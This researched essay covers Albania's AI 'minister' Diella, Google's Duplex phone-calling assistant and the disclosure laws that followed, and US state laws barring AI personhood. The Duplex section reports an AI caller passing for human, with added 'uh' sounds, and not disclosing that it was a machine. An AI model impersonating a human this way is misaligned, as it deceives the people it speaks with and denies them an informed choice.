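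Diella was not among the sixteen cabinet members President Bajram Begaj approved. Legally, Albania has therefore never had an AI minister, only a prime minister with one additional responsibility. The title also varied. The decree refers to a "Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence", while the opposition complained about a minister of state for innovation and public administration. Diella still received more formal recognition than Sophia, for which no decree is documented.

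Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that the word "minister" in the constitution cannot be separated from a physical person who is accountable to citizens. DW bases this objection on Article 100, which governs the Council of Ministers. Article 103 supports it better, because it opens the office to anyone eligible to be a member of parliament, and only adult citizens are. Ministers must also answer members' questions in parliament. A chatbot could generate a reply, but it could not resign over it or be prosecuted for lying.

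Rama answered through the avatar itself on 18 September, when he gave up the floor in parliament's debate on the government's programme for a video of Diella in traditional costume. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes Diella's line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". The line is true, but it is a weak argument, because the people who drafted the constitution in the 1990s had no reason to exclude machines by name, and a rule that ministers must be eligible for parliament excludes them anyway. The speech also asked members to judge Diella by its function, which was hard because nobody had shown them what it did.

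Opposition members, who already disputed the result of the May election, shouted, banged on their desks and walked out. The government's programme passed with 82 votes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, argued that Rama had created "a second center of attention" and that the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy. The session supports his argument, although members who regarded the parliament as illegitimate might have walked out over something else.

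Sali Berisha, the opposition leader and a former prime minister, who faces corruption accusations himself, asked: "Who will control Diella?" He also called the minister unconstitutional and said his Democratic Party would go to the Constitutional Court, according to Channels TV. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reports that the party would challenge the president's decree. No ruling seems to have followed. A case would have been difficult because the decree appointed only Rama. The judges could have objected to the word "minister", but they would have had no appointment of a machine to annul.

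The wording of the decree thus protected the government in court but undermined its own announcement. It also answered Berisha's question, at least formally, by making Rama responsible if Diella does something wrong.

### An actor's face and an unnamed author

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built the chatbot Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en*. On the e-Albania portal, it answers questions and helps people obtain documents. The speech in parliament, by contrast, was a recorded message, and the government has not identified who wrote it. A month after the announcement, officials had published nothing about the system's training data, its code or the people who supervised it. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot,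 not an autonomous system".

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, who has been an actor for almost forty years. By her account, she signed a contract that let the government use them for one year, for the assistant on the portal. She was at home with her family, watching the cabinet being presented, when she saw her likeness introduced as a minister. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, describes how she laughed at first, then found people addressing her in public as "Minister Diella" and worried about what her double would say in parliament.

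Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a company involved in making the avatar. She asked for a million euros in damages and a suspension until the final judgment. Tirana Times quotes her as asking for "the blocking of Diella as a minister". The government replied that the claim had no basis.

Her case is narrower than the constitutional one and probably stronger. Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that a person's image and voice are personal data under Albanian law, which follows the European Union's rules, and that any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. The court needs only to decide whether a contract for a website assistant also covers a cabinet minister, without having to define a minister. The European Parliament's debate about robots had barely touched on this kind of harm, done to the person whose likeness made the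 machine convincing.

Rama continued to treat the avatar as a character. In October 2025 he told a conference in Berlin that Diella was pregnant with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament.

### Could software clean up procurement?

Rama originally planned to transfer decisions on tenders to Diella gradually. A serious argument for this is that software cannot be bribed or intimidated and has no relatives to favour. A program can also compare thousands of tenders and pick out suspicious patterns, such as a company that always wins by a tiny margin.

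But much corruption happens before anyone evaluates a bid. Suppose a hospital needs ten ambulances, and an official who has taken a bribe adds a requirement that only one dealer's model can meet. That dealer offers the vehicles at 90,000 euros each, and its competitors offer suitable ones at 70,000. An incorruptible program applying that requirement would disqualify the competitors, and the state would pay 200,000 euros too much. The program would also make the purchase look cleaner than it was. To prevent this, the software would have to examine the requirements as well as the bids, and somebody with authority over the hospital would have to act on its warnings.

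The people who run the software can be corrupt too. In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest and other measures against senior AKSHI officials during an investigation into suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that on Diella's first anniversary the agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. These allegations concern the agency's contracts rather than anything the chatbot did. They still undermine the promise of incorruptible tenders, since whoever maintains such a system can change what it looks for.

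A company that loses a tender also needs reasons and somebody whose decision it can appeal. The EU's AI Act does not name procurement in its list of high-risk uses, and its rule on human oversight does not generally require a signature on each decision. DW therefore overstated the Act when it suggested that European law would deal with the problem by classifying such systems as high-risk and requiring a human to approve every algorithm that influences public administration. The Act does not yet bind Albania, although the government has promised to align its laws with the EU's. If Albania ever lets Diella choose suppliers, it will need procurement rules that identify the official responsible for the choice.

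### Diella at the end of 2026

Rama now describes the arrangement much as critics such as Hazizaj did a year earlier. On 25 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy and no algorithm inherits constitutional responsibility. He added that every decision affecting the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held accountable, as Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports. He still presented Albania as the first country to bring AI into the structure of government, although he had given up what was new about the arrangement.

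The change also shows in Albanian administration. In November 2026, Rama announced a ministry for public administration and good governance and its human minister, Adea Pirdeni. At the announcement, he called Diella a servant that would take on part of the work, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*. Estonian officials had already decided in 2019 that their kratts were tools, and unlike Albania, they had not first appointed one to the cabinet.

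Diella's work on the portal has grown. In a post of 2 November addressed to parents and grandparents, Rama wrote that people could now talk to it and that it would guide them through 19 services, from finding the right one to filling in the form (Gazeta Telegraf's *Diella ju ndihmon hap pas hapi* reproduces the message). Diella's own video of 17 November gave totals of more than 3 million interactions and more than 160,000 documents with an electronic seal since January 2025. These are government figures, and they do not show how many people would have obtained the same documents through the old menus. But sparing elderly people a confusing form is a real improvement, and an assistant can do that without being a minister.

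That video was about procurement. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) still calls Diella a virtual minister and reports that it presented a new model of centralised purchasing, which is meant to make tenders more transparent and reduce paperwork. In the script, Diella says it felt honoured when the prime minister asked it to be there. Fourteen months after Rama put it in charge of every public tender, its visible role in the reform was to announce it. There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract, and Albania seems to have no statute that would let it.

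## Google's phone-calling assistant and the duty to disclose a machine

In May 2018 Google demonstrated an assistant whose voice passed for a human caller's on the telephone. Critics complained of deception, whereas critics of Sophia and Diella objected to the titles that people gave to obvious machines. The remedy, telling people that they are dealing with a machine, has since become law in the European Union, China and several American states.

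### Two phone calls

Google Duplex was software that telephoned businesses for users of Google Assistant, the company's voice assistant. On 8 May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of two calls. In the first, a woman's voice booked a haircut with a salon's receptionist. In the second, a man's voice asked a restaurant for a table for four, learned that it took bookings only for larger parties, and asked how long the wait usually was. Neither caller identified itself as a machine. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that the developers cheered.

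Google's engineers trained Duplex for narrow tasks, such as making an appointment or asking about holiday opening hours, and it could not hold a general conversation. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) describes how the system produced its replies. Speech recognition software turned the employee's words into text. A neural network trained on anonymised phone calls combined the text with the sound of the voice, the earlier part of the call and the details of the request. It needed this context because a phrase such as "OK for 4" can mean four people or four o'clock. The network then produced a reply, and speech software read it aloud.

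The engineers also worked on timing. People expect an instant answer to a simple "hello?", so Duplex switched to faster, cruder models and could respond within a tenth of a second. A longer pause sometimes sounded more natural after a complicated sentence.

The "hmm" and "uh" sounds drew the most criticism. They smoothed the joins between different pieces of speech and filled the time while the software was still working. In Google's user studies, people found conversations with these sounds more familiar and natural. But a recorded "one moment, please" would also have let the employee know to wait. An "uh" sounds natural because listeners take it for a person gathering their thoughts, and critics objected to that impression.

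Speech Technology's *Google's Duplex Lets a Bot Be Your Voice* asked whether Google had scripted or edited the recordings, and NZ Herald pointed out that the company had not yet given a live demonstration. Leviathan and Matias maintained that the recordings were of fully automatic calls to real businesses, and in June Google let reporters answer Duplex calls themselves.

The engineers had also explained that Duplex passed calls to a human operator when it could not complete them. In May 2019 Google told The New York Times that a human caller had started about a quarter of the calls, and that people had stepped in on about 15 per cent of the rest. An employee who suspected that the caller was a machine could therefore have been talking to a person.

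### Google's promise

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration horrifying. Fortune (2018) quoted her as saying: "Silicon Valley is ethically lost, rudderless and has not learned a thing." She objected to the lack of disclosure and to the added hesitations, which she thought served to deceive the person on the other end.

Leviathan and Matias had mentioned transparency in their post, but only in the sense that businesses should understand the "intent of the call". A receptionist could learn why somebody was calling without learning that the caller was software. On 10 May Google went further, saying that it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in" and that it had shown only an early demonstration. In the longer statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *Leading Ethicist Says Google Duplex Will Make Us Less Human*, the company added that it had considered transparency important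 from the beginning, though its post had discussed transparency only in the narrower sense.

In the June tests, Duplex introduced itself as Google's automated booking service and told the employee that it would record the call. Google had promised to disclose that the caller was a machine two days after the demonstration. The promise answered the critics directly, so they very probably caused or at least hastened it. Google might have made some announcement anyway, because California law already forbade recording confidential calls without everyone's consent.

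Later in 2018 Google released Call Screen, which used Duplex to answer calls from unknown numbers. It identified itself as a virtual assistant at the start of the call, and reviewers mostly found it useful. Disclosure may have helped its reception, and it also helped that many of the callers it inconvenienced were telemarketers.

### A bill that began with wine

California's bot law, Senate Bill 1001, was introduced before the Duplex demonstration, though it could be mistaken for a response because Governor Jerry Brown signed it less than five months afterward. Robert Hertzberg, a Democratic state senator from Los Angeles, introduced it on 5 February 2018 as a minor change to the rules on returning wine. California legislators often file such placeholders before a deadline and replace the text later. The versions, votes and committee analyses in CalMatters' *SB 1001* (2018) show when each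 change was made.

| Date in 2018 | Event | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Hertzberg substitutes the bot text | Covers any software that a reasonable person online would take for human; audio needs a spoken notice at the start |
| 26 April | Senate amendment | Covers only online accounts |
| 8 May | Google demonstrates Duplex | None |
| 25 May | Senate amendment | Platforms report to the Attorney General only on request |
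| 21 June | Assembly amendment | Covers only deception about sales and votes; spoken notice and platforms' duties removed |
| 24 August | Assembly amendment | Covers only accounts run wholly or almost wholly by software |
| 28 September | Governor signs | Takes effect on 1 July 2019 |

Hertzberg was worried about social media. At a hearing on 16 April, according to Capitol Weekly, he spoke of celebrities who paid companies to build up their accounts and, "most importantly", of elections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018), an analysis written for a hearing two weeks before Google's conference, drew on a New York Times investigation of Devumi, a company that sold followers. Devumi had more than 200,000 customers and about 3.5 million automated accounts, at least 55,000 of which used the names, pictures or other details of real people. The committee's staff also cited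 research on the 2016 presidential election, in which highly automated accounts had produced close to 18 per cent of the Twitter traffic.

### The free speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco non-profit that defends civil liberties online, opposed the bill before and after the Duplex demonstration. In its first letter on 12 April, it objected to a ban on using undisclosed bots to mislead people (EFF, 2018). On 21 May, it explained its reasons in detail and asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill (EFF, 2018).

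EFF mainly argued that a bot usually carries the speech of the person who programmed it, and that the First Amendment protects that speech. Some bots wrote poems or teased people who could not resist an argument. Artists could not make work that depends on uncertainty about whether an account is human if they had to label the account as a bot. A labelling duty also forces people to speak, and American courts examine such requirements closely.

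The organisation's second concern was enforcement. Platforms would have had 72 hours to investigate each report of an undisclosed bot and then label or remove the account. They would have had to guess whether an account was a bot from typing rhythms, mouse movements and internet addresses. They might mistake people for bots because they dictated their posts or hid their location for privacy. Anyone contesting a label might have to reveal their identity. Users could also report opponents to silence them.

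Business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and the Internet Association, complained that the bill's terms were vague and that it burdened websites. Hertzberg narrowed it step by step. The decisive change came in June from the staff of the Assembly's privacy committee, who asked whether the bill assumed that speech through an undisclosed bot is inherently less trustworthy, or only that some people use bots to mislead. If it assumed the former, it covered too much harmless speech. It also covered too little, since a bot could still deceive a company, or lie to a person about anything except being a bot. The staff advised Hertzberg to target fraud in sales and elections, where the state has a strong reason to intervene.

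Hertzberg accepted the advice on 21 June. According to the next committee's analysis, the business coalition then dropped its opposition, although later analyses still list its members as opponents. EFF called the result "a crucial victory", but Hertzberg was less satisfied. In an August interview for *The California lawmaker who wants to call a bot a bot* (Eaves, 2018), he still wanted platforms to look for undisclosed bots because "that, to me, would make it meaningful". Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, praised his foresight but opposed the bill on the day the Assembly passed it.

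### What SB 1001 requires

The law forbids anyone to use a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. It applies only if the user does this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this law.

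Suppose a vitamin company runs an automated account with a woman's photograph, and the account praises the company's pills as a satisfied customer. The company has broken the law because it hid the bot and invented the customer in order to sell pills. If the account posted only accurate prices, the company would still be passing the bot off as a woman, but it probably would not be liable, because the content was true. If the profile included the words "I am a bot", false praise would not break this law either, though it could still break the older law against false advertising.

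In ABTL's *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), Los Angeles lawyer Richard Schwartz described further gaps in the law. An account that passes conversations to a human after a few automated questions may not count as a bot. The law specifies neither a penalty nor who should enforce it. Schwartz doubted that a deceived customer could sue under it directly, although they could cite the breach in a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. Legislators expected the state's Department of Justice to spend only tens of thousands of dollars on investigations and prosecutions, less than the cost of one full-time lawyer. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

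Schwartz and EFF both read the law as limited to platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, but the enacted text is less clear. It defines an "online platform" by that number, but the ban covers bots used "online", which means on any public website or application. The August amendment that added the number also deleted "online platform" from the definition of a bot. A court might therefore apply the ban to small websites too.

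### How far Duplex mattered

SB 1001 does not cover the calls that Pichai played. A phone call to a salon does not come from an online account, and Duplex did not deceive the receptionist about the content of its message, since a customer did want the appointment.

The amendments are strong evidence that the demonstration did not shape the bill. The March version, with its broad definition of a bot and its spoken notice, came closest to a rule for Duplex, though it covered only online communication. Legislators narrowed the definition before the demonstration and deleted the spoken notice six weeks after it. If the calls had alarmed them, they would more likely have kept the notice and extended it to telephones. None of the published committee analyses mentions Duplex, and Hertzberg did not mention it in the August interview, even when he complained about spam calls. Dianne Feinstein's similar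 federal bill, introduced in June, was also about social media.

The Senate passed the bill by 26 to 10 on 30 May, three weeks after the demonstration, with one Republican in favour. After the June and August amendments, the Assembly passed it by 64 to 14, with nine Republicans in favour, and the Senate approved the changes by 32 to 7. The narrower text explains the growing support better than anxiety about telephones does.

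Google listed SB 1001 among the measures it lobbied on between January and March 2018, according to the lobbying records in California Target Book's *SB 1001* (2018). The filings do not include Google's position on the bill, but somebody at the company knew that legislators were discussing undisclosed bots when it demonstrated one.

Duplex had more influence on the public argument. Two weeks after the demonstration, EFF opened a post about SB 1001 with the two calls and predicted that the bill was "only the beginning" of proposals to label bots. California legislators returned to the subject in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) explains that the 2018 law mainly addressed commercial and political deception, and that generative AI had since increased the number of bots.

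### The duty spreads

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these rules. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The rule exempts cases where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, as well as some lawful police uses. Unlike California's law, it applies whatever the subject of the conversation and does not require proof of an intention to deceive. Duplex would have to disclose that it is a machine, and its "uh" sounds would make it harder for Google to argue that this was obvious.

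This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act did not change that date, and offered extra time only for a separate duty to mark generated content in machine-readable form. Companies that fail to disclose face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The European duty also predates Duplex. The Parliament's 2017 resolution and the Commission's strategy, published thirteen days before Google's conference, both included the principle. The demonstration may have made the principle easier to defend when officials drafted the Act, because they could point to a product that broke it.

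Later laws address a different danger, that people become attached to chatbots that act as friends or lovers. Members of the European Parliament had warned in 2017 that people could become attached to robots.

| Law | In force since | Who must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | July 2019 | Anyone using a bot deceptively to sell or to influence a vote | Clearly, with no set moment |
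| New York, AI companion law | November 2025 | Operators of AI companions | At the start, and every three hours of continued use |
| California, SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | If a reasonable user could be misled; every three hours for known minors |
| China, rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Providers of services that imitate human personality and offer emotional interaction | During use, with extra reminders |
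| EU, AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Providers of AI that interacts with people | At the first interaction |

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, followed the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. Megan Garcia campaigned for the law after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself in Florida, following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. When operators repeat the notice to users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least 1,000 dollars per violation, which corrects the main weakness of SB 1001. The law exempts ordinary customer service bots.

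China had required labels on services that simulate human conversation since January 2023. Its newer rules also cover how services are designed. A draft the Cyberspace Administration published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence, and let a human take over when a user threatened suicide. It would also have barred them from making it hard for people to leave. The final rules, issued in April 2026, kept the duty to tell users that they are not talking to a person. One drawback of watching for dependence is that a company can do it only by analysing intimate conversations.

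### Does disclosure change how people respond?

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019) reports the experiment closest to Duplex, in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company were randomly assigned to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as skilled staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80 per cent. Customers cut the calls short and judged the chatbot less knowledgeable and less caring, although its abilities were the same. The effect was weaker when the disclosure came later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

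Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a game in which two players earn more by cooperating, but each can gain by betraying the other. About 700 people played repeatedly against a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and misled the others. Bots that passed for humans drew more cooperation than real humans did. That advantage disappeared when people knew they were playing a bot, and it did not return as they experienced the bot's good behaviour.

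In a more recent study of political persuasion, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy proposal. Some saw a label saying an AI had written it, some saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted support by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it, yet the labels did not significantly change how far people's opinions moved or how accurate they thought the message was.

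The difference may arise because someone choosing a loan over the telephone relies on the caller, while someone reading an argument can judge the argument itself. The results still weaken the case for labelling election bots, but they do not test the harm that worried Hertzberg most, which was large numbers of bots passing for angry voters. Labels would prevent that, even though a labelled message may persuade as well as an unlabelled one.

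Attitudes may also have changed since 2019. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied about 70,000 job applicants in the Philippines, each interviewed by a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Of those offered a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. This suggests that people do not always avoid a machine when they know what it is, though the study did not test disclosure.

For companion chatbots, disclosure is a weak protection because most users already know they are talking to a machine. Character.AI displayed a reminder above its chats that everything its characters said was made up, and according to The New York Times the boy in Florida knew that his chatbot was not a person. SB 243's suicide procedures and China's limits on design address the danger to such users more directly than a notice can.

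### Why disclosure became law and personhood did not

The first reason is that anyone can imagine being the receptionist who chatted politely with a machine, whereas the European Parliament's victims of a liability gap were hypothetical. It is harder to define what the receptionist lost. EFF argued that mistaking a bot for a human is not, by itself, a harm that justifies forcing people to speak, and asked lawmakers to explain why the difference matters in each case. European legislators did not require a further harm to justify disclosure. Their position is easier to defend for phone calls than for art projects, because an employee who knows that the caller is a machine can speak more plainly, refuse a recording or ask for a person.

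Disclosure is also a simple remedy. Duplex needed one extra sentence, while an electronic person would have needed money, a representative and rules for its bankruptcy. Legislators dropped the burdensome part of SB 1001, the platforms' duty to investigate, much as legislators in Europe dropped the compensation fund. But disclosure can greatly reduce sales, as Luo's experiment showed. Disclosure could also hurt deaf people and others who might rely on an assistant to make calls, a benefit that Leviathan and Matias had emphasised, if businesses hang up on it. The loss of sales is an argument for legislation, since a company that discloses voluntarily would lose customers to competitors that stay silent.

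A disclosure duty can apply to an existing company without anyone deciding a machine's legal status. This works well for Google, an identifiable company with an address and lawyers, but badly for the anonymous and often foreign operators of political bots who prompted SB 1001. Hertzberg conceded that the law's jurisdiction ended at California's borders, but hoped companies would apply its standard elsewhere because the state's market was so large.

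## American state laws that forbid machine personhood

Since 2022, several American states have passed laws to prevent machines from becoming legal persons. These laws preserved the existing legal position. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* found that AI systems are objects in law wherever legislators or judges have ruled on the matter. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also held that an AI system cannot be an author under copyright law.

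Legislators still had a reason to act, because American judges develop much of the law case by case and towns pass their own ordinances. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes how lawyers have asked courts to free elephants and chimpanzees through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. These cases have failed so far. About fifty American municipalities have declared some form of rights for nature, though a federal court struck down one such ordinance in Toledo, Ohio, in 2020. A statewide ban on machine personhood takes the decision away from judges and town councils before any of them grants it.

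### Idaho and Utah

In February 2022 Tammy Nichols, a Republican member of the Idaho House, introduced a bill to deny personhood to AI, "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. That wording could have covered humans, who are animals, and companies, which are arguably inanimate objects, so within a week she introduced a corrected version, House Bill 720. It states that "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be ...", but protects the status of companies, towns and other entities that Idaho law had recognised before 1 July 2022. The House passed it by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, and the governor signed it on 31 March, according to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022).

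Nichols told senators that the farm industry had raised the subject with her because it feared that personhood for animals would interfere with its business. The Associated Press article *Bill would bar Idaho’s lands and animals from ‘personhood’* described her aim as preventing new environmental protections. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which supported the bill, based its argument on the right to own and control animals, natural resources and technology. When a colleague asked whether anyone in Idaho was seeking personhood for such things, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive".

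Her one example about machines was a brothel in Texas whose owners, she said, "were getting ready to give workers' rights to those robots". In 2018 a Canadian company had announced a brothel with sex robots in Houston, and the city council quickly banned such businesses. Liebman found no sign that anyone had proposed rights for the robots, and the company had less reason than anyone to do so, since it would have owed them wages. Her example was thus an embellished news story, although the farm industry's worries would probably have led to the same bill without it.

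Utah's law began with a constituent's suggestion. Walt Brooks, the Republican who sponsored it, said he had laughed at first and then read about how environmentalists were using personhood. At the first hearing, in January 2024, his examples were a river in Brazil, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo and dairy cows. The bill also covered AI, but he did not use it as an example. Campaigners in Utah wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake, and one witness cited a university poll in which 60 per cent of residents supported that approach. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement* presented the bill as a response to that campaign.

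The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), in force since 1 May 2024, provides that a governmental entity, including a court or the legislature, "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven kinds of thing. The list begins with AI and includes water, land, weather, plants, astronomical objects and nonhuman animals. The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person under state law, whereas Idaho's law does not define the term.

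Liebman, who teaches animal law and opposes both statutes, attributes them to conservative politics and a moral panic. His account of the sponsors is unsympathetic, but he quotes the recorded hearings at length, and they support his view that neither law was mainly about machines. The sponsors' examples that he reports include neither Sophia nor the European Parliament's electronic persons. Liebman himself mentions Sophia's Saudi citizenship, as the only purported grant of personhood to a robot anywhere.

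### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The newer bills mostly leave out rivers and animals and focus on AI. Cody Maynard, a Republican in the Oklahoma House, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In Oklahoma Voice's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, he also mentioned people who try to marry their AI companions and people who ask whether such systems are sentient. The Tennessee sponsors cited robot chief executives, chatbots on ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*.

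Robot publicity therefore influenced this second group of bills. Hanson Robotics, the maker of Sophia, developed Mika, a well-known robot chief executive, with the rum company Dictador. If the Tennessee sponsors had Mika in mind, a publicity exercise was one of several justifications for the statute. The deaths were a far more serious reason, but defining "person" does not protect teenagers who confide in chatbots.

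| Bill | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho HB 720 | Bars personhood for AI, nature, animals and objects | In force since July 2022 |
| North Dakota HB 1361 | Began as a ban; passed as a general definition of "person" | Became law in 2023 |
| Utah HB 249 | Bars officials and courts from granting or recognising personhood in eleven kinds of thing | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee SB 837 | Excludes AI and machines from "person", "life" and "natural person" | Both chambers passed it in April 2026; reported signed |
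| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Bars personhood for AI | House passed it 94–2 in March 2026; apparently not enacted |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bars personhood, marriage, company office and ownership; sets liability rules | In a House committee; last listed hearing November 2025 |
| Missouri HB 1746 | Declares AI non-sentient; bars personhood and marriage | No enactment reported by June 2026 |
| South Carolina and Washington bills | Deny personhood to AI | No enactment reported by June 2026 |

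The legislatures' own records confirm the Idaho and Utah entries, but sources conflict on some of the others. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published on 29 June, counted nine states and listed Tennessee's bill as pending, which was probably out of date. According to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), the bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2 and went to the governor on 15 April. The same site's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it. A Tennessee bill becomes law even without a signature unless the governor vetoes it. The Regulatory Review also listed the Missouri, South Carolina and Washington bills as pending, but they had probably lapsed, because all three states' regular sessions had ended by then.

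The Regulatory Review treats North Dakota's law as a ban, but Liebman does not, because the final text only defines the word "person" for interpreting statutes. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations, a far more disruptive change than anything the European Parliament proposed.

Few of the session's AI bills became law in Oklahoma. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026) linked this restraint to a presidential order telling states not to stifle the technology. Maynard plans to introduce new versions of some of his ideas.

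Leaving the environment out of the bills made the votes much less partisan. Democrats cast 34 of the 39 votes against the Idaho and Utah laws, which covered it, by Liebman's count. The Tennessee and Oklahoma bills, which left it out, passed by 93 to 2 and 94 to 2, so most Democrats must have voted for them.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The most detailed of these bills is Ohio's H.B. 469, which Thaddeus Claggett, a Republican, introduced on 23 September 2025. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the official summary for legislators, the bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. An AI system could not marry a human or another AI system, or serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint one to such a position would be void. It could not own property either, and whatever it appeared to own would belong to whoever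 was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

The liability rules matter more in practice. An AI system could not itself be liable. Its user or owner would be responsible for any harm it caused, whether through proper use or misuse. The developer or manufacturer would be liable only if a defect in design, construction or instructions had caused the harm. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not by itself reduce anyone's liability.

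Suppose a farmer buys an AI-guided sprayer and follows the instructions, but the machine drifts and kills a neighbour's vines. Under a literal reading, the bill makes the farmer pay without any proof of carelessness, while the manufacturer pays only if someone proves a defect. The customer is therefore liable first, although Claggett presents the bill as a way to stop people avoiding responsibility by blaming machines. He acknowledged this to reporters, saying that companies would not take the blame for misuse if their software was correct.

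A separate rule deals with shell companies. Suppose a haulage firm puts its AI dispatcher into a subsidiary with 10,000 dollars in the bank, and the dispatcher sends a lorry down a closed road, where it injures a cyclist. The cyclist could claim from the parent firm by showing that it had deliberately left the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages, used a corporate structure to obscure or deflect liability, or controlled the decisions about the AI while hiding behind layers of companies. This rule protects victims better than any other part of the bill, and it would work just as well without the clauses on personhood and marriage.

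The marriage clause got most of the attention. Stephen Colbert joked about it on *The Late Show*, and after a hearing in November 2025 Claggett answered the mockery by reading out a social media post about a Japanese woman who had married her AI boyfriend. The post came from the betting platform Polymarket, and Japanese law does not recognise such a marriage. Claggett gave more serious reasons for the proposal in Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). He said that humans are made in the image of God and no synthetic intelligence can be, and that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

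The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists six witnesses at the three hearings, including Claggett. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the bill because it would stop a company from deploying an AI agent and then denying responsibility for what it did. TechNet, an industry group that includes leading AI firms, opposed the bill, calling its liability rules "an existential risk" for developers and arguing that product liability law already covered defective design. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who agreed with the bill's purpose, disputed TechNet's argument, saying that product liability law generally does not cover software because software is not tangible property. If Scott is right, that law would largely not apply to a program sold on its own.

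Scott and TechNet thought the definition of AI far too broad. It covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, even by following fixed rules, and Scott pointed out that spellcheck and satellite navigation would qualify. He also wanted an exemption for open-source developers. Claggett promised amendments, but the committee has not listed a hearing since 13 November 2025. In November 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported that legislators were unlikely to pass any substantial AI rules before their December deadline.

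### The case for a ban

The main argument for a ban is that humans should remain answerable. Legal experts and legislators told Straight Arrow News, in *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who*, that they worried companies could use a machine's personhood to evade responsibility. Critics of the European Parliament's proposal had pointed out the same danger years earlier. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News reported his remarks that month in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Unlike Claggett's religious reason, this argument does not depend on whether a machine could ever feel anything.

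There is also a case for acting early. A company can copy a program a million times in an afternoon. If each copy could own property, sue or claim free speech, whoever controlled the copies would multiply their power. Liebman acknowledges this risk despite opposing the bans. It is also easier to withhold a status than to take it away, and no machine loses anything today by being refused it.

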